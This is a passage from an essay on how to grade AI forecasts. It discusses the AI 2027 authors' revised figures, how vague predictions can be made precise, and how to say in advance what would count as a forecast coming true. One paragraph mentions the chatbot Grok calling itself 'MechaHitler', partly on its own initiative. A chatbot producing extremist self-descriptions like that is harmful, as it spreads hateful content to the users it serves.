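By contrast, a forecaster who uses a probability to mean a frequency can dismiss one bad Brier score as noise. But he has already said that his event belongs to a class, so he should be willing to name the class and count how often the outcome occurs in it.

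### Saying in advance what would count

Two of the AI Futures Project's grades for AI 2027 depend on whether an evaluator uses the authors' original figures or their later corrections. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the same model.

The other revision, to the estimate of uplift (how much AI speeds up software research), lowered the authors' grade. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the grade of 17% was low mainly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, rather than its growth. They had compared their latest estimate of the actual uplift with the prediction as published. After publication, a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed some programmers down, and the AI Futures Project now thinks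 it set its starting value too high. Suppose the authors had put the speed-up at 1.3 in early 2025 and predicted 1.5 by the end of the year, but now believe it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The speed-up would have risen by the full 0.2 they predicted, but measuring from the published starting value would show no progress.

The authors disclosed both revisions and had good reasons for them. An evaluator should still score what they published and give the corrected grade beside it. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their records by finding mistakes in their own work. The Forecasting Research Institute's correction is less of a problem because it came five years before the vote and made the report match the question respondents had answered.

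Even a carefully worded forecast can leave doubt about whether it came true. AI 2027 predicted that in late 2025 there would be no more chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, and a footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked and partly on its own. The authors call this a potential counterexample but don't decide whether it counts as one.

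Other people can make a vague forecast more precise, but the forecaster doesn't have to accept their version. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines "powerful AI" so that Anthropic's prediction can turn out true or false, and gives it about a 6% chance. That 6% is easy to score, but Anthropic could still say that it had meant something less demanding. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. This limits the grader's discretion, which matters as much as limiting the forecaster's when the original forecast gave few probabilities.

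Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote down most of their terms for the olympiad before the result, but left some doubt about when the AI had to exist. The AI Futures Project has listed what it will watch for in 2026, including whether the leading company reaches \$55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of \$2.5 trillion. It also warned that these measures would probably not settle by the end of the year whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. The project would have to state how likely it thinks each outcome is before anyone could score the list as probability forecasts.

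The forecaster who gave 10% to a FrontierMath score of 80% needed only to write a short note at the start of 2026. She could have written that 10% was her credence whether or not companies slowed down, that Epoch AI's published score would decide the question, and that she accepted the logarithmic score. She could have added that the forecast should be grouped with her other benchmark forecasts to assess her calibration, and that the question would be void if Epoch AI withdrew the test without a comparable replacement.
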